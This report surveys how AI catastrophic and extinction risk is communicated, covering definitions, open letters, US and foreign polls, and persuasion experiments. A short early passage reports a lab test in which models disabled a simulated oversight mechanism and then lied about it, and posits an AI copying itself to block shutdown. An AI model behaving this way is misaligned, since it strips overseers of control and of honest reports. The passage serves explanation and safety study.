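# Communicating AI catastrophic risk to the public and to foreign governments

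## What are people being warned about, by whom, and how is the effect measured?

Since 2023, scientists, company heads, campaigners and officials have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm that societies would struggle to survive. They address the public, who mostly know AI as a chatbot, and foreign leaders, whose cooperation any worldwide limit on AI would need. Even people who accept the danger disagree about how to describe it, who should describe it and whether frightening the public helps. Researchers have begun to test some of these questions.

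### The dangers

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse. This could happen through misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to hurt others. For example, someone with little training in biology might get a model to guide them through making a dangerous virus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

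A catastrophe could also come through loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. For example, a system that manages a company's servers might copy itself to machines elsewhere and block every attempt to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues argue that this could happen only if AI systems were able to undermine human control, tended to do so, and were deployed where they had the opportunity. In one laboratory test, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then gave false accounts of what they had done. This behaviour is worrying, but the setting was contrived, so the test doesn't establish how likely a real loss of control is. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary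 abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Existential risk is the most extreme part of catastrophic risk, the chance of human extinction or of permanent, severe disempowerment. In the second case, people might survive, but AI systems would run the economy and the armed forces, and no parliament or general could take back control. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe without being existential, because humanity would recover.

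Lawmakers use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A bad industrial accident can be that size. A politician who promises to prevent catastrophic risk and a campaigner who demands its prevention may mean very different events.

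Superintelligence means AI far more capable than even the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and most warnings about extinction concern AI of this kind. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to use the term for AI in general and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The older meaning was already well established (Tech Times UK, 2026, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem*). Pollsters who ask Americans about "superintelligence" without defining it now risk measuring opinions of chatbots.

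Campaigners who worry mainly about extinction sometimes choose to talk about job losses, emotional dependence on chatbots and weakened critical thinking instead. This report therefore includes those harms, although they are not catastrophic in any of the senses above.

### Who warns, and what the listeners could do

The best-known people giving warnings are scientists, especially Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of the leading AI laboratories have also warned about the technology they sell. Some employees have spoken out after leaving, including Hinton, who quit Google over his fears about AI, as TechSpot noted in 2023. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety organise letters and gather signatures.

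Governments also issue warnings. World leaders who met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

Some experts do not accept the warnings. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They describe critics who consider the idea of uncontrollable AI scientifically unfounded and want regulators to spend their limited attention on present problems, such as the market power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Staff at the Future of Life Institute responded to a similar criticism in *FAQs about FLI's Open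 Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that present harms also concern them deeply and that work on one problem does not exclude work on the other.

A convinced citizen can sign a petition, write to a representative, give money, join a protest or change their vote. The case for persuading the public rests on how policy is made without its involvement. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely decide the outcome. They expect this would favour faster development in the United States.

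A convinced foreign leader can act more directly than a citizen, by licensing or halting the training of large models at home, sharing information about accidents, or signing an agreement that lets inspectors in. But a leader who takes from the warning mainly that AI is immensely powerful may spend more to get it first. Citizens seldom face that temptation, which is one reason a message that works on voters may fail or backfire with foreign leaders.

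Some of the persuasion between countries happens in Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts meant to inform their governments. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, issued a statement in London in April 2026, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites.

### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

Worries about machines escaping control go back to Alan Turing and other founders of computing. The present run of public warnings began on 22 March 2023 with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Bengio signed, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon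 Musk. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

The letter already referred to an "out-of-control race", but it meant a race between companies. Almost immediately, readers asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up. Future of Life Institute staff replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. They also had to explain some of the names on the letter, because it had circulated before its planned release and pranksters had added people who never signed.

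On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center explained that experts found it hard to voice such concerns and that it wanted everyone to see how many others shared them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. None of the three appears on the pause letter's list of prominent signatories, probably because the pause would have halted their work, whereas the statement contains no specific demand. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders had not. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European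 Commission, repeated the warning about extinction before the European Parliament.

Campaigners asked for more in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis about superintelligence. That autumn the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. The Future of Life Institute has since recorded about 134,000 signatures, roughly four times as many as the pause letter drew. In September 2026 resignations and new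 warnings from inside the laboratories caused renewed alarm.

### Awareness, concern, salience and mobilisation

A signature count is weak evidence that a warning has had an effect, since signing a web page takes a minute. Campaigners and pollsters use several other measures and often treat them as interchangeable.

An invented voter, Anna, is aware of the danger if she has heard that some scientists think AI could cause a catastrophe. She is concerned if she tells a pollster that this worries her. The issue is salient for her if she ranks it high against other issues, such as rents, hospitals and war. She is mobilised once she acts on it, for instance by writing to her representative or refusing to vote for a candidate who ignores it.

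Anna can stop at any of these points. She may know the argument and think it silly, or tell a pollster that she is very worried and not think about AI again until the next poll. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls are concerned about loss of control, yet AI comes low when people rank it against other problems. So one campaigner can truthfully say that most people are worried about AI, and another that few people treat it as a priority, because they asked different questions.

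Mobilisation is the hardest of the four to measure, because researchers usually have to rely on what people say in surveys they would do, such as contact their representative, rather than on what they actually do.

### Four ways to test a message

Suppose a campaign group writes a short script to warn people that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, and to ask that companies prove their systems are safe before releasing them. The group wants to know whether the script works.

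The cheapest method is a before-and-after survey. The group reads the script to 100 people at a public library and asks them before and after the reading how worried they are about AI. The number who say they are very worried rises from 40 to 55. The cause of the rise is uncertain, because some listeners may have wanted to please the speaker. The people who came were probably already interested, so the group learns little about those who stayed at home.

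Before-and-after surveys also lose respondents who leave early or skip a form. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard talk about the 2025 book. About 180 people attended, 129 answered beforehand and 113 answered afterwards, but only 89 could be matched across both surveys. Kestin and Soares list self-selection and social pressure among the study's limits.

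Claims about history often have the same weakness. Six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute listed a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, and emergency meetings at the White House as events that had followed it. Millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time during those months, so the order of events doesn't show how much influence the letter had and how much ChatGPT had.

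A survey experiment deals with this by adding a comparison group. The campaigners recruit 1,000 people, and a computer randomly assigns half to read the script and half to read a text of the same length about road repairs. Afterwards, 50 per cent of those who read the script are very worried about AI, compared with 42 per cent of the other group. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should have started out much alike and seen the same news, so the eight-point difference estimates the script's effect.

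It is a rough estimate. With shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n* people each, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

which here comes to about six points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between two and fourteen. With 100 people in each group the margin would be about fourteen points, and the same eight-point gap would be compatible with no effect at all.

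Even a large survey experiment has limits. Participants are paid to read a script that they might have scrolled past on a phone, and nobody argues against it. Researchers cannot tell whether the worry lasts unless they survey participants again some weeks later. A change in worry also may not affect what people rank as most important or how they act.

A MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) test compares messages with each other. If a group tests eight messages on 200 volunteers, each volunteer might see six screens of four messages and pick the most and least compelling on each. Each message then appears about 600 times. The simplest score is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of appearances. A message about jobs with 240 "most" and 90 "least" picks would score +0.25, and a message about extinction with those numbers reversed would score −0.25.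 Trippenbach and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,063 Americans, who each saw 15 screens drawn from 18 messages. They chose the method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly, and a forced choice separates them.

The scores show the order of the messages and the distances between them, but they measure each message only against the others. One message would finish first and another last whether all eight changed minds or none did. Replacing a few messages with weaker or stronger ones would also change the scores of the rest. Picking a message as compelling is also different from being moved by it, so the extinction message could rank last here and still raise worry in a survey experiment. Much of the dispute over how to talk about AI is about whether a low rank of this kind is a reason to drop a message.

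For a dial test, the group invites two dozen volunteers to hear the script while each turns a dial between 0 (strongly dislike) and 100 (strongly like). The average starts at 50, drops to 38 at the words "human extinction" and climbs to 64 when the speaker proposes that companies prove their systems safe. An editor can now see which line to look at, which the other methods allow only if researchers test each line separately. But a low score could mean disbelief or distress, and a speechwriter would treat those very differently. The test also has no comparison group, and two dozen volunteers do not represent a country.

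All four methods need many people who are willing to answer questions, so that researchers can average the results. Heads of government are few and do not volunteer for studies, and researchers cannot randomly assign them to receive a warning. Research on how to convince foreign leaders therefore has to rely on weaker evidence from past negotiations, interviews with officials, and what states have done after being warned.

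## How worried is the public already?

Most Americans now say they are worried that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer rank AI among their most important issues, and the size of the worried majority depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

### The polls of September and October 2026

In the second week of September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay calling on the leading US companies to slow down together.

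Public First, a London polling company, questioned 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico. The interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent moderate. Landymore adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

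Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned), while a quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9 per cent opposed it.

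CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development without stopping it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute in Chicago. In it, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. The answers probably come from the 2,140 adults whom AP-NORC (2026) interviewed between 24 and 28 September.

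All these polls followed the same burst of news, so they may have caught a temporary peak, but answers to broader questions show little sign of one. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the February figure at 63 per cent, almost the same as AP-NORC's in autumn. These two figures are less comparable than they look, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. The September warnings may still have raised fear of extinction in particular.

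### How wording changes the answer

YouGov, an online polling company, has the longest-running American poll question about extinction. It asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first put this question to a very large sample in April 2023. Within two weeks Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, ran a poll partly to replicate YouGov's work, but it asked how likely extinction was within 10 years and within 50. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a June 2026 poll in which The Argument, an online magazine, asked registered voters how likely humanity was to go extinct because of AI.

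| Question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, April 2023, 20,810 adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023, 2,444 adults | 22% moderately likely or more |
| How likely is it within 10 years? | The same poll | 9% moderately likely or more |
| How likely is extinction because of AI? | Jain, May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
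| How large is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Public First, September 2026, 2,064 adults | 63% moderate or more; 37% significant or almost certain |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University, September 2026, 1,202 adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The first three rows come from the same month, so news is unlikely to explain why one figure is five times another. Being concerned about something is different from estimating its probability. A homeowner may be concerned about fire, and buy insurance, while thinking the house is very unlikely to burn down. A concern question also introduces the idea of human extinction before respondents say how they feel about it, and someone who has never thought about the matter may find "somewhat concerned" the natural, polite answer.

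Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. In an older YouGov poll, 44 per cent of respondents thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, twice Rethink Priorities' figure for the next 50 years. In the same poll, 70 per cent said this of nuclear weapons and 67 per cent of world war, so AI was still well down the list of feared catastrophes.

Headline writers choose which answers to group together. Politico's poll could accurately be reported as "about two-thirds see at least a moderate risk" or as "fewer than four in ten see a significant risk".

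Some of the worry may not be about AI specifically. In 2026 YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming one, and 41 per cent were. That is close to YouGov's earlier figures for AI, which suggests that those figures partly measure a general unease about machines, though many respondents may have had AI in mind.

Answers about what should happen depend just as much on how the question is asked. When Public First offered two options, 48 per cent favoured pausing development and 31 per cent favoured continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30 per cent favoured stopping development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent favoured slowing down. Many people who would otherwise back a pause seem to choose a middle option when one is available.

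Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents could say the same of every other goal on the list, so the result shows that they approve of the goal but gives little indication of how they rank it. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards does mention a drawback, slower development, but most Americans already think AI is moving too fast and see slowing it as a benefit. The 86 per cent would be more impressive if the question had mentioned a drawback that respondents would feel, such as more expensive services or a delayed medical treatment.

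### Extinction and other harms

People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to pick one, so the 33 per cent figure doesn't measure how many people fear loss of control.

The harms people most expect are more ordinary. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March and the other in June and July. Respondents said whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. They were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, where 69 per cent expected a negative effect and 6 per cent a positive one. Sixty-one per cent expected a negative effect on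 children's safety online, and 58 per cent on jobs. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57 per cent to 16.

Groups that worry more about AI causing extinction do not always expect more everyday harm from it. In YouGov's older poll, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the United States, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. The contrast may partly reflect the years between the polls, during which the kind of person who uses AI changed. Familiarity could also plausibly make AI seem both more useful and more powerful. Enthusiastic users may not be the hardest audience for campaigners warning about extinction.

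### Why worried people still rank AI low

Between 8 and 12 October 2026, a month after the alarm began, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in November's congressional elections. Eighty-five per cent named the economy, 84 per cent the cost of living, 69 per cent health care, 64 per cent the war with Iran and 35 per cent AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war also led Gallup's October survey. Thirty per cent of registered voters told Gallup that the construction of data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, was extremely important to their vote.

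In The Argument's June poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues. That figure and AP-NORC's 35 per cent don't show that salience rose over the summer, because AP-NORC's respondents could name as many issues as they liked. Gallup's regular question is stricter still. Gallup asks for "the most important problem facing this country today" and offers no list, so respondents have to think of AI themselves.

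The Argument's poll also shows that voters who thought AI likely to wipe out humanity were hardly more inclined than other voters to rank AI among their top two issues. Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction from AI likely, and about 2 of those 27, or 7 per cent, ranked AI in their top two. About 4 of the other 73, or 5 per cent, did the same. Rounding alone could produce a difference that small.

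Jain and a colleague explain this by arguing that the threat stays theoretical until people see the effects of AI in their own lives, but that opinion can move quickly once it becomes real. They cite abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would do in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The comparison is imperfect because the Court's decision took away a right that people already had, while AI has not yet caused a comparable loss.

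People also expect the harm to fall on somebody else. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs but only 30 per cent feared for their own. People facing a rent increase or a hospital bill, by contrast, know that it affects them. Voters can also hardly base their vote on AI unless they see a difference between the candidates on the issue, and Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling it.

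Many people may have no settled view of AI and invent one when a pollster calls. If so, their answers should change a good deal from one survey to the next. Annenberg could check this because 1,241 people took part in both of its surveys, four months apart. The correlation between their two answers on AI's overall effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 no relation. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66, so their opinions were about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour, although the 0.64 leaves out many who were unsure. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, which people think about less, and answers there could well be less stable.

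### Liberals and conservatives

Concern about extinction did not rise steadily after the first warnings. On YouGov's question, it fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 43 per cent that November (1,989 adults). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36 per cent for a survey with almost the same wording at the end of 2024. YouGov's figure was 43 per cent again in June 2025. AI systems improved greatly during those two years and campaigners kept issuing warnings, so neither automatically makes people more afraid.

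By September 2026, liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in the latest poll, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

The gap is recent. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. It also varies from question to question:

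- On speed there is almost none. In a poll ending on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.
- On the risk to humanity it is moderate. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to call destruction "almost certain".
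- On regulation it is large. Annenberg's summer survey had 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans saying that the government had done too little.
- On seriousness it is larger still. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

Small gaps between the parties could be due to chance, because each party is only part of a survey's sample. In AP-NORC's September survey, the margin of error was 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so a gap has to exceed about six points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap on speed is smaller than that.

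Liberals may have become more worried about AI for several reasons. President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction and opposed slowing development, and people who distrust him may take the opposite view. Or liberals may be more worried about most things while he is in office. Some evidence supports this second explanation. Saad reports that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most election issues, and when YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned. If general worry explains the change, liberal concern about AI could subside under a Democratic president even if nobody changes their mind about the technology.

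A party divide would both help and hurt campaigners. An issue that one party adopts gets money, candidates and time in Congress, which AI safety has mostly lacked. But the other party's voters may start to see the warning as an opponent's slogan, as happened with climate change in the United States. Laws passed by one side are also easier for the next government to repeal, and most federal bills need some votes from both parties in the Senate and the president's signature.

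The polls don't show conservatives turning against the warning so far. In Politico's poll, Trump voters favoured pausing AI development over continuing it by 44 per cent to 40, and Harris voters by 58 to 28. A Republican who opposes a pause therefore takes one side of a nearly even split among the party's voters, while a Democrat who does so goes against a clear majority. Campaigners who want support from both parties can still find it among conservatives, and would hurt their chances most by treating concern about AI as a liberal position.

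### Outside the United States

Britons were also growing more worried in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But the British and American figures can't be compared directly because the polls asked different questions. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). A Briton and an American who both put the chance at one in fifty might answer "unrealistic" and "somewhat concerned" respectively, and a newspaper could then report a difference between the two countries even though the two people agree.

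AI was not a leading national worry in most of the world at the start of the year. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey that asked people in many countries to name their country's most important problem. The economy came first, with a median of 23 per cent, followed by work, politics and safety.

Evidence on China is much thinner. The polling company Ipsos has repeatedly found that Chinese respondents are far more likely than Americans to expect AI products to bring more benefits than drawbacks. Some of that optimism may be genuine, since new technology has accompanied decades of rising incomes in China. But the polls may also overstate it, because online samples in China tend to over-represent educated people in cities, and because respondents who know that the government promotes AI may hesitate to criticise it to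 a pollster.

Asking people about AI's benefits also reveals little about how much they fear catastrophe. Americans expect AI to help medical research, and many also worry that it could threaten human survival. Chinese citizens might hold both views too. Surveys about AI products therefore can't support either campaigners' claim that the Chinese public shares their fears or opponents' claim that it doesn't.

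Pollsters could compare countries better by repeating one carefully translated question in each and tracking how the answers change over time, since a quirk of translation or a national habit of cautious answering should affect every round about equally. For sensitive opinions, they could use a list experiment, which lets almost all respondents keep their own view private. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which. The other half see the same three plus a fourth, that AI could escape human control. If the two groups average 1.6 and 2.0, about 40 per cent agree with the fourth statement.

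## Do arguments about extinction change people's minds?

People who read or hear an argument that AI could cause human extinction usually then consider extinction somewhat more likely. Their average estimates have risen by about one to eleven percentage points, depending on the argument and how researchers asked the question. None of the researchers reports surveying the same people again weeks later.

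### Asking the same people twice

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of extinction risks, ran some of the earliest tests. For its *Paper Summary* (2023), Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. In each of ten surveys, 50 people read a news article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's fears about AI. Before and after, they estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

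Georgiadis also asked participants to list the events most likely to cause extinction. After the article or video, an average of 40 per cent ranked AI higher or added it to their list. This figure probably exaggerates the effect. People don't always give the same list twice, so some would move AI up and others down even if they had seen neither. Georgiadis counted moves up as successes but grouped moves down with no change. People also think of AI more readily when they have just read or watched something about it.

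The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes a second round in April 2023, in which 50 Americans read or watched each of seven articles and videos. The average estimate rose by about 4 points for the items with the least effect and 11 for the one with the most, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. For several items, the average estimate rose a good deal but the median rose little, which suggests that a few people changed their estimates a lot and most hardly changed theirs.

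Neither round had a comparison group, and participants could easily have guessed what the survey was for. They also knew less about the subject than people do now. Before reading anything, about 7 per cent named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and about 12 per cent did in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* later reported double the April figure. An argument that was new to most readers in 2022 may have less effect on people who have already heard it.

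### The Harvard talk

The audience at Harvard University in March 2026 heard a much longer case. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after, attendees picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

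Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
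| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all.

The newcomers' average rise of 12 points is fairly modest. The middle ranges were each 20 points wide, so nine of the 15 people moving up by one range would produce that average. Two experts moving down could easily be due to chance. Attendees also described their earlier knowledge only after the talk, so someone who had just heard many unfamiliar arguments might have decided that they had known very little beforehand, which could explain part of the pattern.

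The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and arrived far more worried than most specialists. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, gave a median of 5 per cent. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

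Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he helped measure his own persuasiveness. The answers were anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to please him. The result is still useful to someone planning a similar talk, because the audience will probably also be volunteers.

### "I am now more concerned"

Some researchers ask people only once, after the message, whether it changed their views. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked how reading it had affected their concern. Seventy-nine per cent said they were more concerned, and Wilson concluded that concern about AI is easy to influence.

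The number is much less impressive than it sounds. Three of the five answers participants could choose were "slightly", "moderately" and "much" more concerned, and the other two were "no change" and "less concerned", so someone picking at random would report greater concern three times in five. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

The main problem, which better answer options would not solve, is that people have to remember how worried they were a few minutes ago, and most have never put a number on it. They may instead reason that a frightening text must have frightened them, or give the answer they think the researcher hopes for. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares compared two separate answers and found that 33 per cent of people gave a higher probability after an hour of discussion. Their figure measures probability rather than concern, but the gap between it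 and the self-reported 79 per cent suggests caution about asking people how much their views have changed.

Researchers can randomly assign people to read a warning or not, then compare how worried the two groups are, so nobody has to remember how worried they were before. Those who read the warning may still guess its purpose and overstate their worry out of politeness. Researchers can make the purpose harder to guess by mixing the questions about AI with many others.

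### What counterarguments do

Outside surveys, people who hear warnings about AI usually hear counterarguments too. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) gives some idea of how people respond to seeing both sides. Katja Grace and Nathan Young of the research group AI Impacts ran four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again.

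At first, every argument came with a list of counterarguments. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI systems will be highly competent, gain power, and steer the future against human interests. One counterargument is that it is unclear whether AI would have goals that are bad for humans. Another is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which have not ended humanity.

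Of the 40 people whose answers Grace reports for this version, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. Many of those who lowered their estimate had still called the argument fairly compelling.

Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, roughly 100 (20 per cent) raised their estimates, 75 (15 per cent) lowered them and 65 per cent did not change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points, which is a very small effect, and the gap between the number of people who moved up and the number who moved down is close to what chance could produce.

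One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found it the third most compelling, but it came third from last at raising their estimates, so the real arguments may have had some effect of their own. With about 45 readers per argument, though, the ranking is unreliable. Participants also changed their estimates much more often with a slider than with buttons or a text box, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place.

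Grace calls the polls small and scrappy, and the evidence on counterarguments is weaker than a proper experiment would give, because the versions with and without them ran in different rounds and nobody assigned people to them at random. The result is still a reason for campaigners to test their scripts against opposing arguments. Most people seem unsure enough of their estimates that a few lines of objection can sway them more than the argument itself.

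The Harvard audience also heard objections, but its estimates went up. Soares was there to answer them, whereas the lists gave objections without replies. A reader of Grace's report suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which would show whether people are reacting to the objections themselves or just to learning that objections exist. If replies make the difference, a campaigner would do better to raise the obvious objections and answer them than to leave them for an opponent to raise.

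### Results from randomised experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest randomised test, with three experiments conducted in 2024 on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

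The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is about what would happen if one person in four moved up a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that increase was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

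The capability question was also ambiguous. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so someone who thinks AI is extremely powerful but expects people to keep it under control could still give a high answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Their strongest result therefore shows that headlines make AI seem more dangerous, but it is less clear that headlines make readers expect a catastrophe.

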